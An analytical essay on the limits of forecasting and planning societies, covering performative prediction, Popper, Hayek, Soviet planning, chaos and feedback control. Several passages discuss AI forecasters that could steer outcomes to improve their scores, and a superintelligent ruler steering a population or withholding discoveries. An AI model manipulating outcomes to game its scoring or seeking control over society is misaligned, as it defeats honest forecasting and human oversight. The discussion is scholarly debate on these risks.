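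This answers Morgenstern only in a weak sense, because the pollster is still five points out in every election. Perdomo shows that such accuracy may be of little use. In his example, the true probability of an event is always one point closer to 50% than the forecast, so it is 31% after a forecast of 30% and 79% after a forecast of 80%. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is right on average, but her Brier score is about 0.25, no better than a coin toss. Another forecaster announces 0%. The event then has a 1% chance of happening, so his expected score is 0.01. That score makes him look very good at predicting the future, but he got it because his announcement all but prevented the event.

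The proof also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own characteristics and the forecast about her. This assumption fits a patient or a pupil better than a demonstrator, whose decision depends on what the people around her do.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the people a model learns from react to its predictions differently from everyone else. An app's existing users may come to behave as it predicts while potential new users do the reverse. In the worst case, the model looks increasingly accurate on the available data as it becomes wrong about the wider population. The researchers found a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it, but retraining on the distorted data can sometimes improve the guarantees on how well the model will perform in the wider population.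 The problem matters to any government that learns about its people from those it already watches or serves.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that the feedback between a model and what it predicts is a permanent condition of applied machine learning, not a technical fault to eliminate, so institutions have to keep managing it. This seems the safer assumption for models that affect a whole society, because laws and habits change too often for anyone to count on finding a stable model.

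### Secret forecasts and influential forecasters

A forecast cannot change what people do if the forecaster keeps it secret and does not act on it, so reflexivity is no argument against forecasts of this kind. If a security service privately puts the chance of a blockade at 30% and does nothing, the forecast is still subject to the ordinary errors of prediction, but not to errors caused by the forecast itself. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the ordinary errors were the main obstacle to social prediction anyway.

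A ruler, however, wants a forecast so that he can act on it. Suppose he sends police to guard the road whenever the forecast chance of a blockade is 20% or higher, and their presence cuts the real chance from 30% to 5%. If his adviser tells him 30%, he sends the police and the real chance is 5%. If she tells him 5%, he does nothing and the real chance is 30%. No number she gives him can be correct, even though the public knows nothing about the forecast, because the ruler's own behaviour changes abruptly at 20%. The same kind of jump caused the pollster's problem.

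She can avoid this problem by giving him two probabilities of a blockade, 30% if he does nothing and 5% if he sends the police. Both can be right. But to work them out she has to know how the police would change the outcome, and her past data may come from years when the government behaved differently, the difficulty Lucas described. If the ruler sends the police and the road stays clear, he can't tell whether they prevented a blockade or nobody had planned one. The police may also make matters worse, as they did in Nepal.

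Influence can also improve a forecaster's record. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. As a reader's comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains, a forecaster who can affect it can earn a better score either by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. The optimal model in the school example makes the outcome more predictable at the expense of accuracy. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider the same incentive in an AI system whose answers to questions about the future can change that future. They propose training the system as if its answers had no effect on events, so that it gains nothing by steering them. The answers would still have effects, and if several could each come true, somebody would have to decide which one the system should give.

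How far anyone can move a population depends on how persuadable people are, which trials of persuasion test more directly. But finance offers a well-studied case of a forecast that changed what it forecast. In the 1970s, traders in Chicago began to use a formula by Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) to price options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found that market prices fitted the formula rather poorly at first, and that the fit improved as traders relied on it. In their phrase, the model "made itself true". The close fit lasted until the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, traders have charged much more for protection against another crash than the original formula implied.

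## Arguments from knowledge that no forecaster or planner can have

An economist in 1965 who tried to describe the options market of 1985 would have needed the Black-Scholes formula, which traders were using by 1985 but nobody published until 1973. If he had worked it out himself, he would have discovered it eight years early. The philosopher Karl Popper thought every forecast of history faces this difficulty, because what people will do depends partly on what they will discover.

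### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper opposed "historicism", his name for the view that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict the course of history. He had Marxism and fascism in mind. The chapters of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) first appeared as articles in the 1940s, and argued only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface to the book, Popper added what he considered a refutation:

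1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Therefore historicism has set itself an aim that it cannot achieve.

Popper's reason for the second step was that nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. If a forecaster can describe a future theory well enough to use it, the theory already exists. He also claimed to have proved that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it gets those results only by doing the work, and by then they are no longer in the future.

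Popper still accepted conditional predictions, which state what will happen under certain conditions, and he wanted social scientists to test their theories with them. One of his examples was that a government cannot introduce tariffs on farm products and reduce the cost of living at the same time. A social law like this rules out some outcomes without predicting which one will happen. He also recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small, reversible reforms whose effects people can observe and correct. A revolution changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change had which effect. It also concentrates power in a government that tends to silence anyone who reports that the revolution is failing. Laplace had given rulers similar advice more than a century earlier.

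### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made Popper's point the first of four reasons why human affairs are unpredictable. He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person would have to describe a wheel, and so would have invented it.

MacIntyre's second reason is that people cannot predict their own undecided choices. A woman who has not yet decided whether to take a job cannot know that she will take it, since knowing would amount to having decided. Her friends may be able to predict what she will do, but they cannot predict their own undecided choices, which may affect her.

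The other two reasons are conflict and accident. Opponents try to be unpredictable and to mislead one another, and they may not even agree on what game they are playing. MacIntyre's example of accident is Napoleon's cold, which supposedly led him to leave much of the fighting at Waterloo to Marshal Ney.

MacIntyre wanted to undermine the authority of managers and officials who claim special skill in directing other people. Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, traces his hostility towards them back to the "radical, anti-elitist humanism" of the early British New Left. But MacIntyre thought social life was partly predictable. People keep to timetables and catch more colds in winter, and he accepted that social scientists can find reliable statistical patterns without being able to explain them.

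### What these arguments exclude

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could have predicted his idea in detail without thinking of it first. But H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, with little idea of how to build one. A forecaster can therefore say what an invention will do, and estimate how likely it is to arrive, without being able to invent it.

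An essay on Mises Wire identifies the second premise as the key step of Popper's argument. The premise is convincing about the content of discoveries but much weaker about their uses or pace. It also doesn't fully support the third premise, because much of the future depends very little on new knowledge. For example, the number of forty-year-olds in a country twenty years from now depends mostly on the number of twenty-year-olds today. Popper limited his conclusion to developments that the growth of knowledge can influence.

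MacIntyre's reasons also do not rule out predicting probabilities. If a footballer chooses at random where to aim a penalty, the goalkeeper cannot know which way to dive, but both can state the odds. The friends of the woman with the job offer can be 90% sure that she will accept. Together these arguments show that detailed foresight will often fail, but not how large the irreducible error is. Only measurement can establish its size, which could be huge for the politics of the next century and tiny for next month's bread sales.

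Suppose that a superintelligence could discover in a week everything that people would otherwise discover in the next fifty years. Popper's proof shows only that it could not predict its *own* later results. It could know what humans were going to find out, but it would also have to foresee research grants, quarrels and lucky accidents in laboratories to predict when.

To predict history, a superintelligence would have to avoid influencing it. Once it shared or used what it had found, history would begin to depend on its own later discoveries and decisions, which it could not yet know. MacIntyre saw the same difficulty in theology, since a God who knew everything that would happen would have no decisions left to make. If there were two superintelligences, each would also have to account for the other's future ideas. So greater intelligence weakens Popper's argument a lot for an observer but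 much less for a ruler. A superintelligent ruler might still have great control, because it could choose which discoveries to release.

### Hayek's scattered knowledge

Popper's argument concerns knowledge that does not exist yet, while the economist Friedrich Hayek's concerns knowledge that people already have but a planner cannot gather. Hayek's argument came out of a dispute that began in Vienna after the First World War. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* recounts that Otto Neurath argued that the war had shown that a state could plan a complex economy, and that money might become unnecessary. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that if the state owned all the factories and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Planners then could not tell which way of making something was cheapest.

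Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, held that no single mind ever has all the information needed to find the best plan. If one did, he granted, the problem would be "purely one of logic". A shipper makes a living from knowing which freighters are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about opportunities that last a few days. Statistics leave out such facts because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

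Hayek thought prices solve this problem. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them know why the price rose, and they don't need to.

National totals are much steadier than the fortunes of particular firms. Some statisticians attributed this to the law of large numbers, by which random changes cancel out. Hayek thought there were too few firms for that, and that the totals stay steady because people adjust all the time, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. His explanation counts against comparing a society to a gas, as Asimov's psychohistory does. If he was right, a forecaster who treated the steady averages as laws of nature would be badly surprised when people could no longer make the adjustments.

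Later writers often describe Hayek's knowledge as "tacit", meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words, like a baker who judges dough by touch. Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the word, though it fits much of what he describes. In a 1968 lecture he argued that competition also creates some of the knowledge. Nobody knows the cheapest way to make a shoe until rival firms have tried to undercut one another. A planner with enough sensors could collect many local facts, and might learn tacit skills by watching people work, but could not collect the lowest cost of a shoe before somebody had found it. This part of Hayek's argument resembles Popper's, which also concerns knowledge that nobody has yet.

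### Replies from Lange and Kantorovich

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board would announce some prices and tell the managers of state firms to treat them as fixed. Each manager would choose the cheapest method of production and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would then lower the price of goods that piled up in warehouses and raise the price of goods that people queued for. This way, it could correct its errors without forecasting anything.

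Hayek objected that such a board would revise prices too slowly and set them for categories that were too broad. It would revise the price of timber every few months, while a market prices each load according to where and when it is sold. He also doubted that managers who did not risk their own money would search hard for cheaper methods. In an essay from the 1960s, Lange answered that a computer could now solve all the equations in less than a second, and compared the market to an old-fashioned calculating device.

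The mathematics for this already existed. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming in 1939 while helping a plywood trust divide work among its machines. The method finds the most valuable combination of outputs that limited inputs allow. Suppose a workshop has 100 kilos of cotton and 80 hours of machine time. A towel is worth 3 points and takes 1 kilo and 1 hour. A sheet is worth 4 points and takes 2 kilos and 1 hour. The best plan is 60 towels and 20 sheets, worth 260 points. One more kilo of cotton would raise the total to 261 points, and one more hour instead would raise it to 262. So at the margin cotton is worth 1 point a kilo and machine time 2 points an hour.

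These "shadow prices" are a good answer to Mises, because planners can use them to value a machine even if nobody can buy one. But to calculate them, planners must first know the stocks, the recipes and the relative value of towels and sheets, and Hayek said no planner would have those data.

### How large the calculation would be

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out whether a computer could do this for a whole country. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, used the best guarantee available for solving such problems. With $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the number of steps is proportional to

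$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

If the number of constraints grows with the number of products, the time needed to solve the problem grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$. A problem a thousand times larger then takes $1000^{3.5}$, or about 30 billion, times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a useful plan has to distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow. With only a thousand locations, the planner must choose 12 billion quantities, and the computation takes about a thousand years instead of one second. Accepting a rougher answer saves very little time, because computing time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. As far as anyone knew, calculating only the prices and leaving the rest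 to managers would be just as hard.

The estimate of a thousand years is too pessimistic because the formula covers the worst case. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who have defended computerised planning since the early 1990s, point out that a coat needs dozens of inputs, not millions. If each of the 12 billion items has a hundred direct inputs, one pass through the whole table takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a modern supercomputer can do in under a second. A modest number of passes can find a plan in which supplies match needs, but that plan may be far from the best one. Fixed costs make the best plan even harder to find. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly.

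Better computers weaken this objection, but two of Shalizi's other objections have little to do with computing speed. The first is that people will lie to the planners about what they have and what they can do, and he knows of no good mathematical remedy. The second is that somebody has to decide the relative values of billions of items, such as how many towels a sheet is worth, on behalf of people who disagree.

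### What Soviet planners did

The Soviet planning committee, Gosplan, never came close to calculating an optimal plan. For each of about two thousand important products, its staff drew up a balance of expected supplies and uses. If steel was short, they raised the target for steel, which required more coal, which required more steel for the mines. They worked largely by hand and had time for only a few rounds of corrections, so they regularly promised factories materials that would not exist.

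More computing would have helped here, but only with decent data. The blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

Much of the data was bad because the people who supplied it had reasons to distort it. Gosplan based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so a sensible manager hid spare capacity and hoarded materials. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, notes that a manager judged by quantity did better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 excellent ones. According to the review, though, the novel treats the allocation of goods as the main problem. In the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

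Kantorovich saw firsthand that better mathematics would not fix this. After the war, a railway carriage factory in Leningrad used his method to cut steel sheets with less waste. By his colleagues' account, the factory then got into trouble because it could no longer meet its scrap metal quota.

Soviet planning did give the state real control over a few priorities. The country industrialised quickly in the 1930s and built more tanks than Germany during the war. Planners could achieve this because they had few goals and could deprive everything else of resources. The system was much worse at providing a wide choice of decent consumer goods, such as shoes. People also suffered enormously under it, and the seizure of grain contributed to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933.

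The Soviet record is strong evidence about false reports and bad incentives, but weaker evidence about what a planner with honest data and a fast computer could do, because nobody tried this. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to manage the economy, but in 1970 the leadership declined to build the full version, partly because of rivalry between ministries.

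### Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government made a more modest attempt. In 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, to help run a rapidly growing number of nationalised firms. His system, Cybersyn, connected factories to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories sent a few figures each day, such as output and absenteeism, and a program on a single mainframe checked them for unusual changes. It alerted the factory first, and higher officials only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. Beer wanted to leave most decisions to people on the spot, so the design avoided some of Hayek's objections.

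When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring down the government, officials used the telex network to find out where food and fuel were short. By the organisers' account, loyal drivers kept essential supplies moving with about 200 trucks. The rest of the system remained unfinished. In her history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), Eden Medina reports that by May 1973 it covered only about a quarter of the nationalised firms, and those only partly. Figures often arrived too late to be useful. The futuristic operations room was a prototype that never went into regular use. Pinochet's coup in September 1973 ended the project.

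Cybersyn could show that a mill's output had fallen, but it could not supply spare parts that foreign firms refused to sell, or stop inflation of several hundred per cent a year. Lack of computing was a lesser problem, since processing a few figures from each factory did not require much. The system ran too briefly to show whether managers would have begun to send in false figures.

### Whether AI changes the argument

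The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) thinks that AI faces the same limit as the planners, and that the debate about AI is in important respects the same as the old one about socialist calculation. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, he says that no AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to "an absence of adequate data" rather than randomness, because too many factors matter and people influence one another.

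Sunstein's examples show less than he suggests, because they only show that certainty was impossible. A good forecaster in 2006 could have given Obama a modest chance of winning and been well calibrated. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein accepts that a powerful AI might give accurate ranges of probability, though he expects some of them to stay wide. He also concedes that an AI that could "know everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. This is close to the view of Laplace, who attributed every limit on prediction to missing information.

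The two debates also concern different questions. A planner who has to supply enough guitars needs to notice quickly that they are selling out, but does not need to know which singer will become famous. An AI could therefore be poor at the kind of prediction Sunstein discusses and still run a supply chain very well.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the best case that machine learning has weakened Hayek's argument. It argues that AI can turn local and tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and send to its headquarters, and that AI lets headquarters process far more of this data. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from checkout data.

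Their model makes the argument precise. Imagine a chain of $N$ similar cafés whose headquarters can keep track of only $K$ of them. Let $\lambda$ be the factor by which central coordination raises the value of extra effort, and $\alpha$ the share of that value that a manager could get without headquarters. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would expect. If it can, central ownership is sure to be more efficient whenever

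$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 100 cafés and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés, coordination has to make effort nearly five times as valuable for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination has to make effort just over 20% more valuable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find signs of this shift well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to schedule dough mixing and free samples at each shop. The four largest American retailers now have over 40% of the market, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. But the growth of chains is weak evidence about planning a society, because Walmart buys from suppliers at market prices and can tell from its profits whether its plans are working. Shalizi had already argued that firms can plan because making money gives them one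 clear goal, and that a government has no equivalent.

AI could also decentralize decisions. Goldfarb points out in a reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that a franchise's headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives a café owner the same skills, she may no longer need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about command economies. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning but thinks that Hayek's argument still holds.

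AI has weakened Hayek's argument about local facts the most, because tills, phones and satellites now record many of the facts he thought could not enter statistics. AI has also made some progress on tacit skills, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig admit that systems that learn from past data can fail in rare situations.

AI has helped planners least with the knowledge that competition creates. An AI can learn from prices and sales, but a planner who abolished the market would cut off that data. The AI could run its own experiments, for instance by setting up rival shoe factories and comparing their costs. That might work, but it would bring back a good deal of competition under a single owner. The factories' managers would also still have reasons to mislead the AI. Although a satellite can check whether a cotton field exists, it can't measure how much more a manager could produce with more effort.

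## Chaos, and steering without forecasting

Popper argued that forecasters lack knowledge that nobody has yet, and Hayek argued that planners lack knowledge that is scattered among millions of people. Chaos would be a problem even for a forecaster who knew every law and had almost perfect measurements, because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system and soon ruin the forecast.

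### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how fast errors grow in a simplified game of pinball. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them. Each disc has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two discs is at least 5 cm.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance $d$ apart. Because the disc is round, they hit its surface at angles that differ by at least $d/R$ (in radians). Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference, so their paths now diverge by at least $2d/R$. By the time they reach the next disc, the distance between them is at least

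$$d_{\text{next}} = \frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d.$$

Twelve bounces multiply the distance by $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. An uncertainty the width of an atom ($10^{-10}$ m) becomes 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disc. One ball could hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it.

Better instruments help little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets us predict the ball's path for about three bounces, and a camera a million times more accurate extends that to about twelve. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision possible even in principle, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exact its velocity can be. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, quantum mechanics alone would permit about ten million times more precision for an 80-gram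 ball, but that would add only ten more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits some abilities of any superintelligence that has to obey the laws of physics, even one with unlimited computing power. Their answer to Laplace is that someone who knew the present exactly might be able to calculate the future exactly, but approximate knowledge isn't always enough for even an approximate forecast. Their example is weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

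Intelligence is still useful in a chaotic world, because the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Kathmandu on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be wetter than December. In harder cases, the statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

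### Whether societies are chaotic

To show that a system is technically chaotic, researchers need fixed laws and a measured rate at which two nearly identical starting points separate. Meteorologists can estimate this rate by running a simulation of the atmosphere twice with slightly different starting values. Nobody can rerun a country's history from a slightly different starting point, and people change how they behave as they learn.

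The clearest evidence of chaos in groups of people comes from traffic, according to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023). Engineers model traffic as a fluid, and its rate of flow can vary chaotically. Some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical, because chaos in such a complicated system is hard to tell from noise and traders would exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared. Within individuals, single neurons can behave chaotically, but scientists disagree about whether recordings of normal whole-brain activity show chaos or noise.

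Small accidents can change history. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a thought experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But this sensitivity alone does not make a society chaotic in the technical sense. In Granovetter's crowds, replacing one person makes an enormous difference near a tipping point and almost none elsewhere. Many disturbances also shrink instead of growing. If a commuter misses her train, she catches the next one, and the delay has no noticeable effect by the following morning.

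So for most questions about society, chaos is only an analogy. It is a reasonable one, since detailed forecasts of politics probably become useless beyond some horizon. Heninger could calculate that horizon for pinball, but we can't use the analogy to work out whether the horizon for politics is a week or a decade away.

### How to balance a broom

Professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce around among the discs. Heninger describes how they catch it with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to the flippers. He takes this as evidence that chaos limits a player's ability, since nobody can plan a consistently good strategy around something unpredictable. Critics reply that the players' success proves chaos doesn't limit them. The critics are right about scoring, because the twelve-bounce limit applies only to predicting a ball among the discs, and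 a player who keeps the ball away from the discs doesn't need that prediction.

People can also control an unstable system directly through feedback, which means measuring it often and correcting it each time. Small errors also grow exponentially in a broom balanced upright on a palm, although the broom is not chaotic. If the hand stays still, the broom's lean grows roughly fivefold every half second, so a lean of one millimetre becomes more than 60 centimetres in two seconds.

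Let $x_t$ be the lean in centimetres, $u_t$ the correction she makes by moving her hand, and $w_t$ the effect of draughts, which is at most 1 cm in either direction. Half a second later, the lean is

$$x_{t+1} = 5x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

Suppose she can see the lean to within 0.1 cm, and always moves her hand to cancel five times the lean she sees. The remaining lean is five times her error, at most 0.5 cm, plus at most 1 cm from the latest draught, so it never exceeds 1.5 cm, however long she continues. She only has to know what the broom will do in the next half second. She has no idea which way it will be leaning in ten seconds, because that depends on draughts that have not happened yet.

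Her method is easy to break, however:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the broom |
|---|---|
| She sees the lean half a second late | The lean can reach 8.5 cm |
| She sees it a full second late | The lean can reach 43.5 cm |
| Her strongest correction is 10 cm, and the lean has already reached 3 cm | The lean grows to 5, 15 and then 65 cm |
| She can see only half of the lean | The lean grows 2.5-fold every half second |
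| Her corrections push the broom the wrong way | The lean grows tenfold every half second |

Feedback works on chaotic systems too. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed nudges can keep a chaotic system on a regular path that it would otherwise soon leave. Small nudges are enough because the system's sensitivity magnifies them, just as it magnifies errors. A controller can even stabilise some unstable systems without measuring them. If a motor shakes the pivot of a rigid pendulum up and down fast enough, the pendulum will stay balanced upside down.

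According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires acting on the same kinds of things that disturb it, before the disturbances grow too large. Its *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day. AI Impacts considers complete control of a human brain impossible, because it would require more than one intervention a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the brain. But a ruler may only need people to pay their taxes and not gather in protest, which does not require complete control of anyone's brain.

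### Whether a population can be steered this way

Feedback needs fast measurement and strong enough controls. It also works much better when the people affected do not resist. Electricity grids meet all three conditions. Operators forecast demand a day ahead so that enough power stations are ready, but they do not know who is about to boil a kettle. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current drops within seconds, and power stations respond almost at once. Customers have no reason to resist, since they want the lights to stay on.

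Inflation is harder to control. Central banks usually get new figures once a month, and a change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect. Like someone who sees the broom late and moves her hand slowly, they have to rely on forecasts as well as feedback. The Bank of England aims for 2% inflation, but the rate reached 11.1% in October 2022. It was back at 2% in May 2024, partly because energy prices had fallen.

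Political unrest is even harder to control. Nepal's government fell within five days of blocking social media, which left it little time to measure the effect and correct the mistake. Governments have few ways to respond in a crisis, and force can make the unrest worse, as it did when police in Kathmandu shot protesters. Frightened people also hide what they think, so rulers see only part of the discontent.

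Rulers can instead copy the pinball professionals and keep the population out of situations that the rulers could not predict. If a government prevents crowds from forming, it does not have to know how large they would become. East Germany's rulers managed this for decades after the revolt of 1953. But preventing crowds does not remove the discontent, and the government loses one of the few reliable signs of how discontented people are.

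### Chess, poker and room above humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point about chess in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An ordinary player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, because she would have to play as well as it does. But she can easily predict that it will beat her. They expect that as an AI steering the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

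The comparison shows that an unpredictable path can lead to a predictable result, but not that a superintelligence could steer a society. We trust Stockfish to win because chess programs have beaten people for decades, and no machine has a similar record of steering countries. Chess is also a game where both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance.

Poker is a better comparison because the cards are random but good players still beat bad ones over many hands. Sotala reports that Kahneman and Klein agreed that poker and warfare are very uncertain but that good moves reliably improve the odds. They thought long-term political forecasting offered practically no reliable clues to learn from. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about whether governing a society is more like poker and warfare or more like long-term political forecasting.

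Limits on prediction also matter less to the contest between humans and machines if humans are far below them. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine cannot do better. Machines are far better than people at chess. Neither people nor machines can predict a pinball for long. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that predictions normally become useless beyond some point in the future, because uncertainty builds up until more computing power does not help. Sotala accepts that such limits exist and could apply to forecasts about societies, but answers that this does not mean humans are close to them. He points to superforecasters, people whose forecasts scored among the best in large tournaments. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead, so the other participants had not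 reached the limit.

### Barak and Edelman on long-term plans

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass humans at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They doubt it would have much advantage in long-term strategy, because a forecaster's errors grow as she looks further ahead, until a simple rule of thumb does as well as the most sophisticated model. Beyond that point, more intelligence doesn't help. They call societies "chaotic" in this sense, and say in a footnote that they do not mean the formal definition.

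Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI advisers and one run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the humans could then check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might have a plan that, like a queen sacrifice in chess, makes sense only in light of a huge number of possible moves and countermoves, and the board would have to trust it blindly for years. They think the real world is too unpredictable for such plans to work well, and conclude that humans with good short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that had long-term goals of its own.

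As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. They argue that if running a country or company depended mainly on processing information, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

This is weak evidence. The company heads earned far more than the doctors, but their scores nearly matched those of lawyers, so the pattern depends heavily on which professions one compares. The scores also show whom voters and boards choose, but they don't measure how much better a cleverer leader would do. AI Impacts offers another explanation, that leaders also need charisma, and few people combine it with very high intelligence. It also considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because finding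 good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world is difficult and many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that a superintelligence's advantage would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

Feedback is another problem for Barak and Edelman's argument. An AI that excelled at short-term tasks could pursue a distant goal without an elaborate plan by correcting its course every day. They could fairly reply that humans with AI tools would do the same, but the contest would then depend on who could measure and act faster, which we can't determine from an argument about long-range forecasts.

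### Narayanan and Kapoor on irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give people the wrong idea about superintelligence. Machines easily beat humans at chess because it rewards fast calculation, which matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think trained humans are already close to the best possible performance, because most of the remaining error is irreducible.

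Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They specify "against their own interests" because participants in many persuasion tests had little to lose. In one, an AI tried to get participants to give a £20 bonus to charity, something many people do willingly. Anyone can test both predictions, though Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some details are still open, such as how much allowance to make for badly calibrated human forecasters.

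Their argument needs two claims, that the irreducible error is large and that humans are close to it. The first could be true without the second. Suppose the best human forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.15. If the irreducible part is 0.14, even a superintelligence can hardly improve on them, but if it is 0.08, a superintelligence could remove nearly half of their error. The forecasters' record would be the same in both cases. An AI can also read far more than a team of people before a deadline, so it may be able to reduce some error that they can't, like the error in the guess about Laplace's unopened urns.

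*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, gives the example of protein folding. By its figures, people had got stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The remaining error had looked hard to reduce but was only a limit of human ability, and the task did not depend on speed. This is a good argument against treating a plateau in human performance as a fixed limit. The argument is weaker for elections, because voters, unlike proteins, can react to a forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar objection about how much data a learner needs, arguing that if there is an ultimate limit, there is no reason to expect it at the human level.

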